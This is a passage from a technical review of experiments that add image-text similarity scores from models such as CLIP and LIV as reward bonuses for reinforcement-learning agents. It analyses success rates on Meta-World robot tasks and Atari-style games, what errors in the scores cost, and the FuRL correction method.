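| Push a puck | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reach a position | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Close a window | 60% | 60% | 60% |
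| Open a window | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| **Average** | **37%** | **28%** | **38%** |

Agents that received only the similarity score averaged 0%. They failed even to close the drawer, which every agent with the task reward learned to do.

The differences between the three columns are based on very few runs. Each trained agent either always succeeds at its task or always fails, because the simulator is deterministic and the test removes the randomness from the policy. With five runs on each of ten tasks, one run therefore changes the average by two percentage points. LIV's 28% is 14 successful runs out of 50, CLIP's 38% is 19, and the sparse reward's 37% is 18 or 19. Opening a door shows the largest gap, with no successes for LIV and two or three for the sparse reward (the reported 50% cannot be exact, because five such runs can only give multiples of 20%). But if three successes were spread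 at random over ten runs, all three would fall in the same group of five one time in six. The trial gives no sign that CLIP's score helped and only weak evidence that LIV's score hurt.

The four tasks that the sparse reward alone never solved are a better test of the bonus, which is meant for agents that never succeed by chance. Neither score led to a success in any of the 40 runs on these tasks. Fu and colleagues point out that two of them, inserting a peg and placing a puck, require the arm to grasp an object and then move it, and none of their methods solved either. Their own method, which corrects the score during training, did learn the other two tasks, pressing the button in every run and pushing the puck in four out of five.

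Another control tested whether the content of the LIV score mattered. The researchers passed LIV's image and text embeddings through two small networks with random, untrained weights and used the similarity of the outputs as the bonus. This scrambles much of the relation between image and text. The agents still averaged 24%, only two runs fewer than with the intact LIV score.

The sparse-reward baseline depended heavily on whether the goal moved. In the main trial, each seed had one hidden goal position that never changed. When the goal moved from episode to episode, the average for the sparse reward rose from 37% to 49.8%, and the result for the position-reaching task rose from 60% to 100%, probably because a moving goal sometimes lands where the arm is going anyway. The gain of nearly 13 points in the average is larger than the loss with LIV. Fu and colleagues did not test the raw score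 with moving goals.

LIV did no better than CLIP when agents also had a task reward. This is also surprising, because LIV had beaten CLIP on Meta-World when a planner used the score as its only reward.

### The arm that stops beside the handle

Fu and colleagues plotted the gripper's path in two tasks. In the door task, the gripper moved to where it would be once the door was open, but it never touched the handle. It stayed there, and the agent collected no successful episodes during training. In the window task, the gripper moved up to the window and stopped, again without touching the handle, a failure also shown on the project page. An image of the arm in its final position looks much like an image of the finished task, even if the door is still shut.

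The researchers describe these agents in one place as trained on the similarity score alone and in another as trained on both rewards. The discrepancy matters little for the door task, because an agent that never opens the door gets the same task reward at every step and only the similarity score can guide it.

This probably has a different cause from the hovering gripper in the theory, though the behavior looks similar. For that gripper, waiting earned more reward than finishing once ρ exceeded 0.033, and Fu and colleagues used 0.05. But the 0.033 threshold assumed no penalty for waiting, whereas Fu and colleagues subtracted 1 from the task reward at every step, so their agent received −1 until it succeeded and 0 on success. A score of 0.30 adds only 0.015 per step, far too little to offset that penalty. If success ends the episode, the threshold rises from 0.033 to 3.3. If the episode continues,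 the subtraction changes nothing, and the thresholds from the earlier example are 0.2 or 20, depending on how often success is rewarded. All of these are well above 0.05.

On the button task, the LIV bonus could not have rewarded waiting. Zhou and colleagues plotted the LIV score along an expert's run and found it was negative throughout, so the bonus was a small extra penalty.

Finishing the task was therefore still the best policy, and the agents failed because they never discovered this. Before the first success, every step earns −1 plus the bonus, so only the bonus distinguishes one step from another. A small weight may not help much, because SAC also rewards varied behaviour and, in Fu and colleagues' settings, automatically adjusts that reward to keep the policy at a fixed level of randomness. When the other reward differences are tiny, the reward for variety shrinks until the policy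 follows them anyway. In principle, weights of 0.001 and 0.05 would draw an agent that has never succeeded to the same corner. But the network has to estimate returns of around −100 and may miss very small differences, so a low weight probably leaves the agent more random.

### One weight and one instruction per task

Fu and colleagues also varied ρ on two tasks with moving goals, opening a drawer and pressing a button. Large values usually did poorly because the inaccurate score distracted the agent from the task reward. Small values could slow learning or increase variation between runs. However, this test used the researchers' corrected score. They report results for the raw score only at ρ = 0.05, so another weight might work better, probably a lower one, since the raw score contains more errors.

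No single weight is likely to suit all ten tasks. If the score ranges from 0.20 to 0.22 in one task and from 0.20 to 0.35 in another, the same ρ makes the difference in bonus between good and bad states 7.5 times as large in the second task. Fu and colleagues write that they did little tuning, which is reasonable for a baseline but makes its results weaker evidence against the raw bonus in general.

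The short instructions given to all the agents in the main trial may also have limited how much the score helped. In another test on the same two tasks, the researchers replaced "Open a drawer" with "Grab the white handle and open the green drawer", and the agent learned faster. With the meaningless text "None", it usually did poorly. The longer instruction names things visible in the picture, which may better suit a model trained on captions.

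Finally, the simulator's plain renderings differed from the images the models were trained on, and Fu and colleagues blame this difference for most of the score's errors. If they are right, the same trial might turn out better with a real camera, but they ran all their experiments in simulation.

### Later trials on the same benchmark

More recent work uses the raw score mainly as a baseline for new methods. Zhou and colleagues (*MARVL*) ran Fu and colleagues' code on eight Meta-World tasks with five seeds, and included an agent that received the sparse reward plus the LIV score. Their method had a higher success rate than this agent on all eight tasks. Fu and colleagues' LIV agents performed worse on average than their agents without a bonus, which contradicts Zhou and colleagues' description of the agent with only the sparse reward as the lower bound on performance.

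Another test by Zhou and colleagues comes closer to using the raw score. Their method fine-tunes CLIP and then suppresses low scores, which they regard as background noise. When they added the scores without this filter, agents took longer to learn to open the door, and performance on the button task collapsed. These scores still came from a model improved by fine-tuning, so ordinary CLIP scores would probably have done no better.

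Müller and Kudenko also compare the sparse reward alone with the sparse reward plus a directly added bonus, but their bonus comes from a model trained on a vision-language model's preferences between pairs of images, not from a similarity score.

### Three games with long instructions

Huang and colleagues tested the bonus on longer tasks, with PPO as the learning algorithm:

- In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent followed 97 hand-written instructions.
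- In MiniGrid, it had to touch at least three objects in the right order, in a maze of nine rooms, and received a reward of 1 only for the complete sequence.
- In Crafter, it followed a fixed list of steps that led to mining a diamond.

The agents trained for about a million frames in MiniGrid and Crafter and for eight million in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The researchers acknowledge that eight million is very few for that game, which they estimate takes about a billion frames to master.

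They tested two similarity bonuses, named after the earlier methods they adapted. Pixl2R scores the latest frame against the current instruction. ELLM- scores the change over a stretch of frames. It simplifies ELLM, a 2023 method by Du and colleagues in which a language model suggests goals during play. Both bonuses used CLIP fine-tuned on expert play from the same games, with 80,000 training pairs each for MiniGrid and Crafter but only about 300 for *Montezuma's Revenge*. For comparison, they also trained agents with DEIR, a novelty bonus that does not use the instructions.

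The performance measure comes from the Crafter benchmark. If s_k is the success rate on instruction k and N is the number of instructions, then

score = exp[(1/N) · Σ ln(1 + s_k)] − 1

This is close to a geometric mean, so it favours agents that succeed at least occasionally at every goal. For example, a hypothetical MiniGrid agent that reaches the first object in 90% of episodes, the second in 30% and the third in 5% would score 24.7, although its average success rate is 42%. If it never reached the third object, its score would nearly halve, to 13.1.

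| Added to the task reward | Montezuma | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (PPO alone) | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R and DEIR | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| ELLM- and DEIR | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

Huang and colleagues mostly compare the similarity bonuses with DEIR, and conclude that they fall short of it. But DEIR more than doubled PPO's score in MiniGrid, so a bonus could fall well short of it and still be better than no bonus. A fairer test compares agents that differ only in the similarity bonus, which means Pixl2R with PPO alone, and Pixl2R plus DEIR with DEIR alone. The table has scores for twelve such comparisons. The similarity bonus lowered the score in ten and raised it slightly in two, both in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

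The three games are not equally informative, because all six agents did about equally badly in *Montezuma's Revenge*. If the score covers all 97 instructions, with success rates in percent, a score of 0.151 is equivalent to carrying out three instructions every time and none of the others. On the same assumption, the lowest score in the table is equivalent to 2.8 instructions and the highest to 3.4.

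The large drop in Crafter scores may have come from the fixed list of instructions rather than from errors in the similarity score. Huang and colleagues found that the list hindered the agent, for example because it didn't cover what to do when a zombie attacks. Even with an error-free similarity score, the agent might have done worse than PPO alone.

MiniGrid provides the strongest evidence of harm. Pixl2R scored 12.4, with a spread of 2.4, against 24.9 for PPO alone. Adding Pixl2R to DEIR, which explores for novelty, lowered the score from 55.5 to 17.3, below PPO alone. The result for ELLM- alone is less certain, because it scored 19.4 with a spread of 10, which is larger than its distance from PPO. MiniGrid is also the game that looks least like photographs, as its rooms contain only simple coloured shapes.

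The program may have made errors worse by moving on to the next instruction once the bonus for the current one reaches its cap of 2.0, whether or not the agent has carried it out. At a score of 0.5 per frame, this takes four frames. If the agent reaches the cap without touching the first object, the program starts to reward it for the second. The agent then earns no bonus for going back to the first object, even though the task requires it.

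### Two earlier successes

Goyal and colleagues had reported much better results in *Montezuma's Revenge* in 2019. Their 15 tasks were short trips from a fixed starting point to a fixed goal, such as climbing down a ladder or getting past a skull. They trained PPO agents for 500,000 steps. For each task, they did ten runs with the task reward alone and thirty with the language reward added, ten for each of three descriptions. They chose the weight of the language reward for each task based on results from the other 14.

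On average, the agents with the language reward needed 28% fewer steps to complete 903 episodes, the total completed by the agents without it. In a test after training, they also completed significantly more episodes on eight tasks and did about as well on the other seven. Averaged over all tasks, they succeeded more than twice as often.

These tasks were easier than one with a truly sparse reward. An agent that completes 903 episodes in 500,000 steps succeeds about once every 550 steps. That is an average across tasks that differed widely, but in the easier ones, at least, the agent had plenty of successes to learn from without any bonus. The language reward mostly sped up learning on tasks that were already feasible.

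The one task that got worse had descriptions such as "Jump once then down". The scoring model had trouble with the word "jump", probably because players usually jump while moving left or right and describe all these actions in the same way. On another task, the researchers added random noise to the model's output, and the language reward helped even when the noise was large. The errors that trapped the robot arm may be much harder to overcome, because they were the same on every visit, while random noise changes from step to step and isn't tied to any particular place.

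A year later, Goyal and colleagues tested the idea on the robot arm in *PixL2R*. They took 16 scenarios from a pool of 13 Meta-World tasks, all chosen because a better reward was known to help there. They trained 15 agents on each scenario, five for each of three descriptions, for a total of 240 runs with the language reward. Fu and colleagues' trial had 50 runs for each score.

Besides beating the sparse reward alone, the language reward improved on a hand-written dense reward, raising the average number of successful episodes from 79.4 to 126.9. Goyal and colleagues then changed one part of the scoring model at a time to find out what the gain depended on:

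| Scoring model, added to the hand-written reward | Successful episodes | Significant gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4 | – |
| Full model | 126.9 | Yes |
| Last frame only | 133.5 | Yes |
| Word order ignored | 138.3 | Yes |
| Frame order ignored | 78.4 | No |
| One camera instead of three | 100.4 | No |
| Trained only to tell matches from mismatches | 102.0 | No |

The last row is the most relevant to CLIP. The full model was trained to estimate progress, with a target of 1 for a complete video with a matching description, 0.5 for the first half of that video, and −1 for a complete video with a mismatched description. When the researchers trained the model only to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones, the gain was no longer significant. CLIP is also trained to separate matches from mismatches, without any measure of progress.

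Building this scoring model took a lot of work. It learned from about 1,000 videos of the robot completing the same 13 tasks with the objects in other places. To make the videos, the researchers first trained a policy for each scene with the hand-written reward that the language was supposed to replace. They note that human demonstrations would also have worked.

### Why the results differ

Huang and colleagues attribute the earlier successes to easier conditions. They argue that the 2019 method worked on individual sub-tasks of *Montezuma's Revenge*, and report that the agent struggled when they tried the method on the full game. They make a similar point about ELLM, whose agents played a modified version of Crafter with simplified observations, information from inside the game engine, and ready-made sequences of actions. Huang and colleagues found that such an agent did no better in the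 original game than one with only a novelty bonus.

Shorter tasks probably help, because an agent has less time to collect false rewards and reaches the real one sooner. But task length cannot explain Fu and colleagues' results, because pressing a button and opening a door are short tasks and come from the same benchmark as the tasks in *PixL2R*.

The form of the bonus is another possible cause. Both studies led by Goyal used potential-based shaping, so an agent gained nothing by staying in a high-scoring place. Fu et al. and Huang et al. added the raw score to the task reward. Goyal's 2019 study is also weak evidence about image-text similarity, because its model used counts of the agent's actions and no images.

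Huang and colleagues' version of PixL2R differs greatly from the original. The original used three cameras, learned to estimate progress, and rewarded changes in the score. Huang and colleagues used a single view and a fine-tuned CLIP, and rewarded the score itself. In the original study, the gain became statistically insignificant when the method used only one camera or was trained only on matches. Huang and colleagues' version might therefore have failed even on the original tasks.

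Adding a score directly sometimes works, however. In *MineDojo*, adding CLIP's score enabled agents to learn to hunt a cow. That task was short, and CLIP had been fine-tuned on eight times as many examples from Minecraft as Huang and colleagues had for MiniGrid or Crafter.

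## Which errors the score makes and what they cost

When agents trained with a similarity bonus do badly, errors in the score are the likely cause, but a failed training run does not show which errors were responsible. To find out, some researchers computed the score for recorded behaviour where they already knew how well the agent was doing. Others replaced the vision-language model with a program that reads the simulator's true state, made it err at a chosen rate, and trained agents on its output.

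### Scores along expert runs

The simplest check is whether the score rises as an expert in a recording gets closer to completing the task. Fu and colleagues plotted LIV's score for an expert pressing a button from above, alongside the gripper's distance from the goal. The score reflected some aspects of the task but often did not follow the distance. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the check on the same task, the score fluctuated and sometimes fell as the gripper approached the button. Raw CLIP scores behaved similarly in their plots.

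Fu and colleagues call such scores "fuzzy" because they capture roughly what is in the picture but get details wrong. They expect larger models to reduce the problem but not remove it, since nobody has trained the model on the task.

Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, plotted three scores over expert episodes in RLBench:

- R3M, a model trained on first-person videos of people, rates how well the instruction explains the change from the first image to the current one. Its training pushes the rating up over the course of a video.
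- InternVideo, a video model, compares the instruction with eight frames spread evenly over the episode so far.
- The CLIP version multiplies two differences, (current image − first image) · (instruction − opposite instruction), where each term is an embedding. For "open microwave", the opposite is "close microwave".

All three scores were too noisy to rise smoothly. R3M's followed the expert's progress best, as its training would suggest. The CLIP result is more surprising, because subtracting the first image should remove whatever stays the same during the episode, such as the table and the walls. Apparently much of the noise comes from things that change, such as the arm.

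Adeniji and colleagues conclude that an agent trained directly on these scores is unlikely to learn stable behaviour. But short dips in the score may do little harm, since an agent learns from rewards summed over many steps. A long dip just before success is more serious. Suppose the score is 0.27 when the gripper touches a window handle, 0.24 while the window slides, and 0.28 once it is open. An agent that has never opened the window gets a smaller bonus whenever it starts to push, and it has never experienced the higher score that follows.

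Expert curves also cover only a small part of what an agent can do, so a score could rise throughout the expert's route and still be higher in states the expert never visits. For example, no expert run includes the pose in which Fu and colleagues' gripper got stuck, at the open-door position with the door still shut.

Zhou and colleagues explain mathematically how a score can fall while the agent makes progress. Cosine similarity divides by the length of the image embedding, and everything in the picture contributes to that length. Suppose the text embedding has length 1, and the part of the image embedding that points toward the instruction grows from 0.30 to 0.31. If the image embedding's total length also grows from 1 to 1.05 because the arm now covers part of the window, the score drops from 0.30 to 0.31 / 1.05 = 0.295. Zhou and colleagues assume that the irrelevant part of the embedding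 is at right angles to the instruction, so their argument shows that the score can drop this way but not how often it does.

### Camera view and task

Zhou and colleagues also looked at what the embeddings mainly represent. They rendered five Meta-World tasks from three camera positions and plotted the image embeddings with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points onto a plane and tries to keep close neighbours together. The points grouped by camera position rather than by task. Pictures of a door and a drawer from the same angle were much closer together than two pictures of the same door from different angles.

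In another test, they switched between cameras every five steps during an expert run. The raw score jumped at each switch, even though the robot was just continuing its task.

These results matter less for trials with a single fixed camera, which include most of the robot-arm experiments, because the camera position affects every image in much the same way and cannot by itself make one state score higher than another. They could matter a great deal for a camera on a moving robot or in a first-person game, where an agent might increase its bonus just by turning to a better angle.

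The same researchers used the original CLIP to compare images from five tasks with the five matching instructions. Each image should have scored highest with its own instruction, but the correct pairs stood out only weakly. This comparison tests whether CLIP can distinguish one task from another, such as a door task from a drawer task. The instruction and scene stay the same during training, so a bonus instead needs CLIP to distinguish stages of a single task, for example by scoring a half-open door higher than a closed one. A model that distinguishes tasks poorly will probably do badly at distinguishing stages, which is harder, but the comparison does not measure this directly.

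### Altered recordings and instructions

Huang and colleagues tested the score with pairs that they had deliberately spoiled. They started with recordings from their three games that matched their instructions, then changed one side of each pair:

- They played the recording backwards.
- They negated the instruction, for example by adding "do not".
- They joined two recordings and two instructions, then swapped the order on one side only.
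- They joined two recordings and two instructions, then cut one half from one side.

The altered pairs should have scored low, because the behaviour no longer fulfilled the instruction. They scored high in all three games, even though the researchers had fine-tuned the model on similar altered pairs as examples of mismatches.

Huang and colleagues describe two underlying problems. In what they call state entanglement, the score depends more on shared words and objects than on what has changed in the world. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" are similar sentences, but the actions have very different results. In composition insensitivity, the score stays high when the agent has done only part of a task or has done the parts in the wrong order. An agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine may earn most of the bonus for picking up the tool.

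Cosine similarity, which they blame, can only compare what the embeddings contain, so it could reflect the order of events if the embeddings recorded it. The input is also a limit, because Pixl2R's single frame often cannot show whether the agent switched off a machine before or after repairing it.

None of the games uses negated instructions, so the score's weak handling of "not" could not have misled the agents. Reversal matters more, because a climb up a ladder looks much like a climb down it played backwards, and the *Montezuma's Revenge* walkthrough includes both. The instructions come one at a time, so the score can get the order wrong only when a single instruction has several parts.

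### Why good test results did not help

The fine-tuned models did well on ordinary test pairs. Huang and colleagues report a precision of 0.98 for the Pixl2R bonus in Crafter, so 98% of the pairs the model accepted were real matches. Agents trained with the bonus still did worse than agents trained without it. The researchers conclude that the errors arise in situations unlike those in the test set.

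That may be right, but the rarity of correct frames could produce the same effect by itself. Suppose that half the test pairs are real matches, and that the model accepts 98% of the real matches and 2% of the mismatches. Its precision is then 0.98. If a beginner fulfils the current instruction in only one frame out of a thousand, the model accepts about one correct frame and 20 wrong ones per thousand, so about 95% of the frames it accepts are wrong. Precision falls, even though the model's error rates are unchanged, because failures make up a much larger share of the agent's frames than of the test set.

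The reported precision of 0.98 is also doubtful. The paper gives a recall (the share of real matches that the model accepted) of 0.98 and an F1 score of 0.76. F1 combines precision and recall, so it would be 0.98 if both were 0.98. With the reported recall, an F1 of 0.76 implies a precision of only about 0.62. The researchers may have averaged the numbers over instructions in a way that explains the gap. In MiniGrid, they report a precision of 0.70 for the same kind of bonus, so about three in ten approvals were wrong even on the test set.

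### Where agents earned the bonus

Huang and colleagues mapped where agents received rewards during training. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents earned the bonus across large areas of the room, not just where they had carried out an instruction. They even earned it for falling off cliffs. They also tended to repeat easy actions that earned it, such as moving in one direction, instead of attempting a well-timed jump.

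MiniGrid and Crafter have no fixed view to map, so the researchers counted the steps between each reward and the agent reaching the goal. They classed early rewards as false positives and late ones as false negatives, since a late reward meant the model had missed the success when it happened. Both errors were common in MiniGrid, which the researchers attribute to the game's abstract shapes.

How common false positives are depends partly on the definition. Huang and colleagues count any reward between 0 and 1 as a false positive if the behaviour does not fulfil the instruction. A raw similarity score is above zero in many states, so by this definition an agent may receive false positive rewards at almost every step. If the score rises as a gripper approaches a window handle, every increase before the window opens is a false positive, even though the bonus is meant to provide this kind of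 guidance. The definition puts these rewards in the same category as rewards for harmful actions, such as jumping off a cliff. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding partly correct behaviour can help exploration, and that their long, very sparse tasks may exaggerate the harm from false positives.

An inaccurate score can still lead an agent in the right direction throughout training. Baumli and colleagues trained agents on the vision-language reward alone, and the true reward rose along with it. The model's errors caused a steady gap between the two, but the researchers never saw the true reward fall while the model's reward kept rising, at least within their training budget.

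More recent models that give a rating instead of comparing embeddings also make errors in both directions. *RoboReward* (2026) describes mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a 2025 Google model designed for robotics. The model gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that successfully pulled a drawer open, and full marks to another that ended its run holding a toy monkey above a towel without clearly putting it down. The paper presents these examples as illustrations, not as a measure of how often each error occurs.

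### Paying for wrong places and missing right ones

Measurements like these show which errors occur but not how they affect the agent's performance. To test this, Huang and colleagues replaced the learned score with an oracle, a program that uses the game's internal data to tell when the agent has reached a subgoal. They then made two faulty versions. The false negative version rewards only subgoals but misses x% of them. The false positive version rewards every subgoal and also gives a one-time reward of 0.1 at wrong places that cover x% of the map. The agents' final scores dropped more with the false positive version.

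However, x% means something different in each version. For example, on a map with 1,000 places and ten subgoals that each give a reward of 1, the false negative version at x = 10 removes one subgoal reward. The false positive version adds a reward of 0.1 at each of 100 wrong places, for a total of 10, which equals the reward from all the subgoals together. The test therefore shows that many small errors across the map do more harm than a few missing rewards, not that one false positive does more harm than one false negative. The imbalance may still be realistic, because a learned score also has many more chances to reward a wrong place than to miss a right one.

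*Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) reports a similar imbalance in agents trained on a reward with random errors. In one version, each negative reward had a fixed chance of turning positive, and in the other, positive rewards could turn negative. False positives slowed learning much more than false negatives.

False positives and false negatives should be equally harmful on average if they occur at the same rate. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A 10% chance of a false positive raises the average reward for failure to 0.1, and a 10% chance of a false negative lowers the average reward for success to 0.9, so either error shrinks the gap between them to 0.9. But when successes are rare, false positives are far more numerous. In 1,000 steps with ten successes, a 10% rate produces about 99 false positives and one false negative, so about nine in ten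 apparent successes are false. The learning method in this experiment also replays episodes as if the agent had been aiming for the place it reached, which makes real successes more common and reduces the imbalance.

Huang and colleagues also tested agents in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent had to leave through a particular door. Most of these agents also received a novelty bonus called RND. The researchers compared three oracles, the first of which was exact and rewarded each subgoal in the right order. The near-miss oracle also gave a small reward anywhere within a certain distance of the next subgoal. The any-order oracle rewarded later subgoals even if the agent had skipped earlier ones. The area under the learning curve is larger when an agent earns more reward sooner.

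| Added to the task reward | Area under the learning curve | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (PPO alone) | All runs failed | 0% |
| Exact oracle | 0.287 | 100% |
| RND | 0.550 | 100% |
| RND and exact oracle | 0.608 | 100% |
| RND and near-miss oracle | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| RND and any-order oracle | 0.051 | 16.7% |

Agents fell off cliffs more often with the near-miss oracle. A falling character can still be close enough to a subgoal to earn the reward, so the reward may have encouraged falling. Results varied widely between runs, with an average of 0.183 and a spread of 0.187.

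The any-order oracle hurt performance the most, although it rewarded steps the agent had to complete at some point. Agents kept pursuing the reward for the last instruction, "walk left to the door", without first fetching the key that opens it. Completing every subgoal would have earned them the largest total reward, but they did not learn to do so in the time they had, even with a novelty bonus.

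Huang and colleagues treat the agent with RND alone as the extreme case of false negatives because it receives no reward for following instructions. On that view, withholding every such reward lowers the area from 0.608 to 0.550, a difference within the spread between runs. False positives lower it to 0.183 or less.

This comparison depends on the novelty bonus, RND. False negatives do little harm only if the agent has some other way to find the goal. Without RND, withholding every subgoal reward lowers the success rate from 100% to zero. The researchers did not test the two faulty oracles without RND, and an agent that would otherwise never leave the room might do better with a near-miss reward than with none.

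### Flipping the labels behind a potential

Müller and Kudenko tested the effect of errors in a reward added through potential-based shaping. The potential comes from a network trained on a vision-language model's choices of which of two images is closer to the goal. To control the errors, they replaced the vision-language model with an oracle on Meta-World's door-opening task. The oracle chose the image in which the door was closer to its goal position or, if the door was in the same position in both, the image in which the gripper was closer to the handle. The researchers varied the oracle's accuracy from 0 to 1 by flipping each label with a fixed probability, and trained 20 agents at each setting.

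Higher accuracy generally led to faster learning. At accuracies below 0.5, most labels favoured the worse image, so the potential encouraged the agent to avoid the goal. These agents tended to perform worse at first than agents with only the sparse reward. But even at an accuracy of 0, where every label was wrong, agents eventually learned to open the door.

An accuracy of 0.6 was enough to speed up learning because the errors were independent, and a network trained on many labels can average them out. If each of 101 labels for similar pairs of images has a 60% chance of being correct, the majority is correct about 98% of the time, so the learned potential can be much more accurate than the individual labels. A raw similarity score repeats the same errors on every visit, so they do not average out.

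Averaging also amplifies errors when accuracy is below 0.5. At an accuracy of 0.4, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time, so the network learns a nearly inverted potential. The network gets no information at an accuracy of 0.5 and complete information, with the sign reversed, at an accuracy of 0.

Müller and Kudenko also say that all the agents with shaping did better than agents with only the sparse reward, even when the labels were incorrect. This seems to conflict with the slow start at accuracies below 0.5, and with their statement that gains in sample efficiency begin at 0.6. The claims are compatible if agents with wrong labels start below the sparse-reward agents and end above them. Many sparse-reward agents never find the goal, which keeps their average low until the end. Müller and Kudenko suggest that a wrong potential may still make exploration more efficient because it keeps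 the agent moving to new places.

The advantage of the agents with shaping may also come from their smaller store of past experience. They learned from their last 200,000 steps, while the sparse-reward agents stored up to a million. With episodes of 500 steps, that is 400 episodes compared with 2,000. Late in training, a recent success makes up five times as large a share of the smaller store, so the agent learns from it more often, which could help whether or not its labels are right. The real vision-language model's labels for the same task were right only 48.5% of the time, about as often as guessing, and agents trained with them also did slightly better than those trained with the sparse reward. A trial of the sparse reward with the smaller store would show how much of the advantage comes from shaping. Until then, there is only weak evidence that wrong labels help, though much stronger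 evidence that they do not prevent learning.

### Why errors ruined one task and not the other

Agents in *Montezuma's Revenge* usually failed when the oracle rewarded genuine subgoals in the wrong order, yet agents at the door succeeded with a guide that was wrong every time. One reason for the difference is that the door is easier to open by chance. In Fu and colleagues' trials, agents with only the sparse reward opened it in about half the runs, whereas PPO alone never left the room in *Montezuma's Revenge*. A misleading reward does less harm when the agent is likely to reach the goal without it.

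The form of the reward also matters. With the shaping that Müller and Kudenko used, agents lost the reward for reaching a high-potential state when they left it. They also earned 1 at every step from opening the door until the episode ended, so one success easily outweighed the whole potential. The oracles in *Montezuma's Revenge* added their rewards directly, and an agent that fell off a cliff near a subgoal kept what it had earned.

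The total false reward depends on how often the agent receives it. In Huang and colleagues' first test, a wrong place gave a reward of 0.1 once, whereas a raw bonus of 0.015 per step adds up to 7.5 if the agent stays in the same pose for 500 steps. Location also matters. A false reward on the way to the goal may do little harm or even help, but one at a dead end draws the agent away from the goal.

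Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so the results don't show which matters most. Two of them work against a raw similarity bonus, since the agent is rewarded for the score's errors at every step and those errors enter the reward directly. Even so, Fu and colleagues' agents with the raw CLIP score did about as well as those with the sparse reward alone, so a badly ordered score does not always ruin exploration.

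## Trials that correct the score or rescue the agent from it

A raw similarity score has the same errors every time the agent visits a state, but researchers can correct it before the agent learns from it. Fu and colleagues tested the raw score and also a method called FuRL, which retrains a small part of the scoring model while the agent learns and lets a helper agent take over when the first one gets stuck. Agents using FuRL succeeded in 76% of runs on ten robot-arm tasks, compared with 37% for the sparse reward alone. Later methods give the bonus only when the score passes a threshold, or measure progress against pictures of the goal. Most of these corrections improved on the raw score, but they need information beyond a one-sentence task description, such as earlier successes, goal images or a recorded demonstration.

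### How FuRL retrains the score

FuRL leaves LIV's image and text networks unchanged and adds a small trainable network, called a head, to the output of each. The heads turn LIV's image and text embeddings into new 64-number embeddings, and the score is the cosine similarity between them. Because only the heads are trained, a full training run takes about three hours on one graphics card.

The heads learn from pairs of images in which image a should score higher than image b. With s for the score, the loss for a pair is

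loss(a, b) = max(0, s(b) − s(a) + 0.1)

The loss is zero once a scores at least 0.1 higher than b. If a scores 0.25 and b scores 0.27, the loss is 0.12, and training raises s(a) and lowers s(b).

FuRL chooses the pairs differently before and after the agent's first success:

- Before the first success, it uses an image of the finished task. If one image is clearly closer to this goal image than another, as measured by the distance between their LIV embeddings, it should score higher.
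- After the first success, images from successful episodes should score higher than images from failed ones. Within a successful episode, each image should also score higher than the image ten steps earlier.

Retraining the score to rank images by time makes it rise along a successful run, which CLIP's own training does not require. Fu and colleagues plotted the retrained score along an expert's run and found that it was generally higher near the goal. It did not approach 1, because the loss concerns only the order of the scores. In a similar plot by Zhou and colleagues, the score stayed below zero for the whole run.

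The instruction probably contributes little to the retrained score. Each task has only one instruction, so the text head always receives the same input, and the image head can learn to match the text head's output in successful states whatever the instruction means. The score is then closer to a detector of success and progress than to a measure of how well an image fits a text, so it is surprising that the meaningless instruction "None" usually led to poor results when Fu and colleagues tested different wordings.

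### The helper agent

An agent that hovers beside the door handle never produces a successful episode to learn from. FuRL adds a helper, a second SAC agent that learns from the task reward alone. At the start of each episode, the program randomly picks a turn length of 50, 100, 150 or 200 steps, and the two agents take turns controlling the arm. If the main agent is stuck in a high-scoring pose, the helper moves the arm away and may touch the handle by luck.

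Both agents learn from a shared store of past steps, but each agent uses its own reward. The helper stops acting once the store holds 2,500 images from successful episodes, and only the main agent takes the final test.

Fu and colleagues tested the full method, a version without the goal image, and a version called Relay, which has the helper but uses LIV's raw score.

| Task | Sparse reward alone | Relay | FuRL without goal image | FuRL |
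|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button from above | 0% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Open a door | 50% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Close a drawer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Open a drawer | 20% | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Insert a peg | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a puck | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Push a puck | 0% | 0% | 40% | 80% |
| Reach a position | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Close a window | 60% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
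| Open a window | 80% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| **Average** | **37%** | **54%** | **70%** | **76%** |

FuRL trains a separate policy on the task reward alone. *MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) misreads this, claiming that the separate policy learns only from the vision-language reward and that FuRL therefore fails when that reward cannot solve the task. The results also contradict the claimed failure, since FuRL solved eight of these tasks and the similarity score alone solved none.

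### Where FuRL's gains come from

With the raw LIV score, adding the helper raised the average success rate from 28% to 54%, or from 14 successful runs out of 50 to 27. Relay's gain over the sparse reward, from 37% to 54%, is harder to interpret because Relay adds both a helper and a bonus. Fu and colleagues did not test two agents taking turns on the task reward alone, so the score may have contributed little to that gain.

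The raw LIV score may have contributed on the button task. Neither the sparse-reward agent nor the agent with the raw score learned to press the button alone, but three runs in five succeeded when the two took turns. The bonus may have drawn the gripper close enough for the sparse-reward agent to find the button by chance. However, switching between any two policies also makes the arm's movements more varied, which might have been enough without the bonus.

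Retraining the score on the agent's own successes added eight successful runs, raising the average success rate from 54% to 70%. This gain depends on the task reward, which identifies the successful episodes. Adding the goal image produced three more successful runs, two in pushing the puck and one in pressing the button, which is too few to be sure it helped.

The pretrained embeddings also contributed. When Fu and colleagues removed them but kept the rest of the method, agents did worse than with full FuRL but better than with the sparse reward alone, so some of the benefit needs no image-text training. With CLIP in place of LIV, FuRL averaged 70%, compared with 38% for the raw CLIP score.

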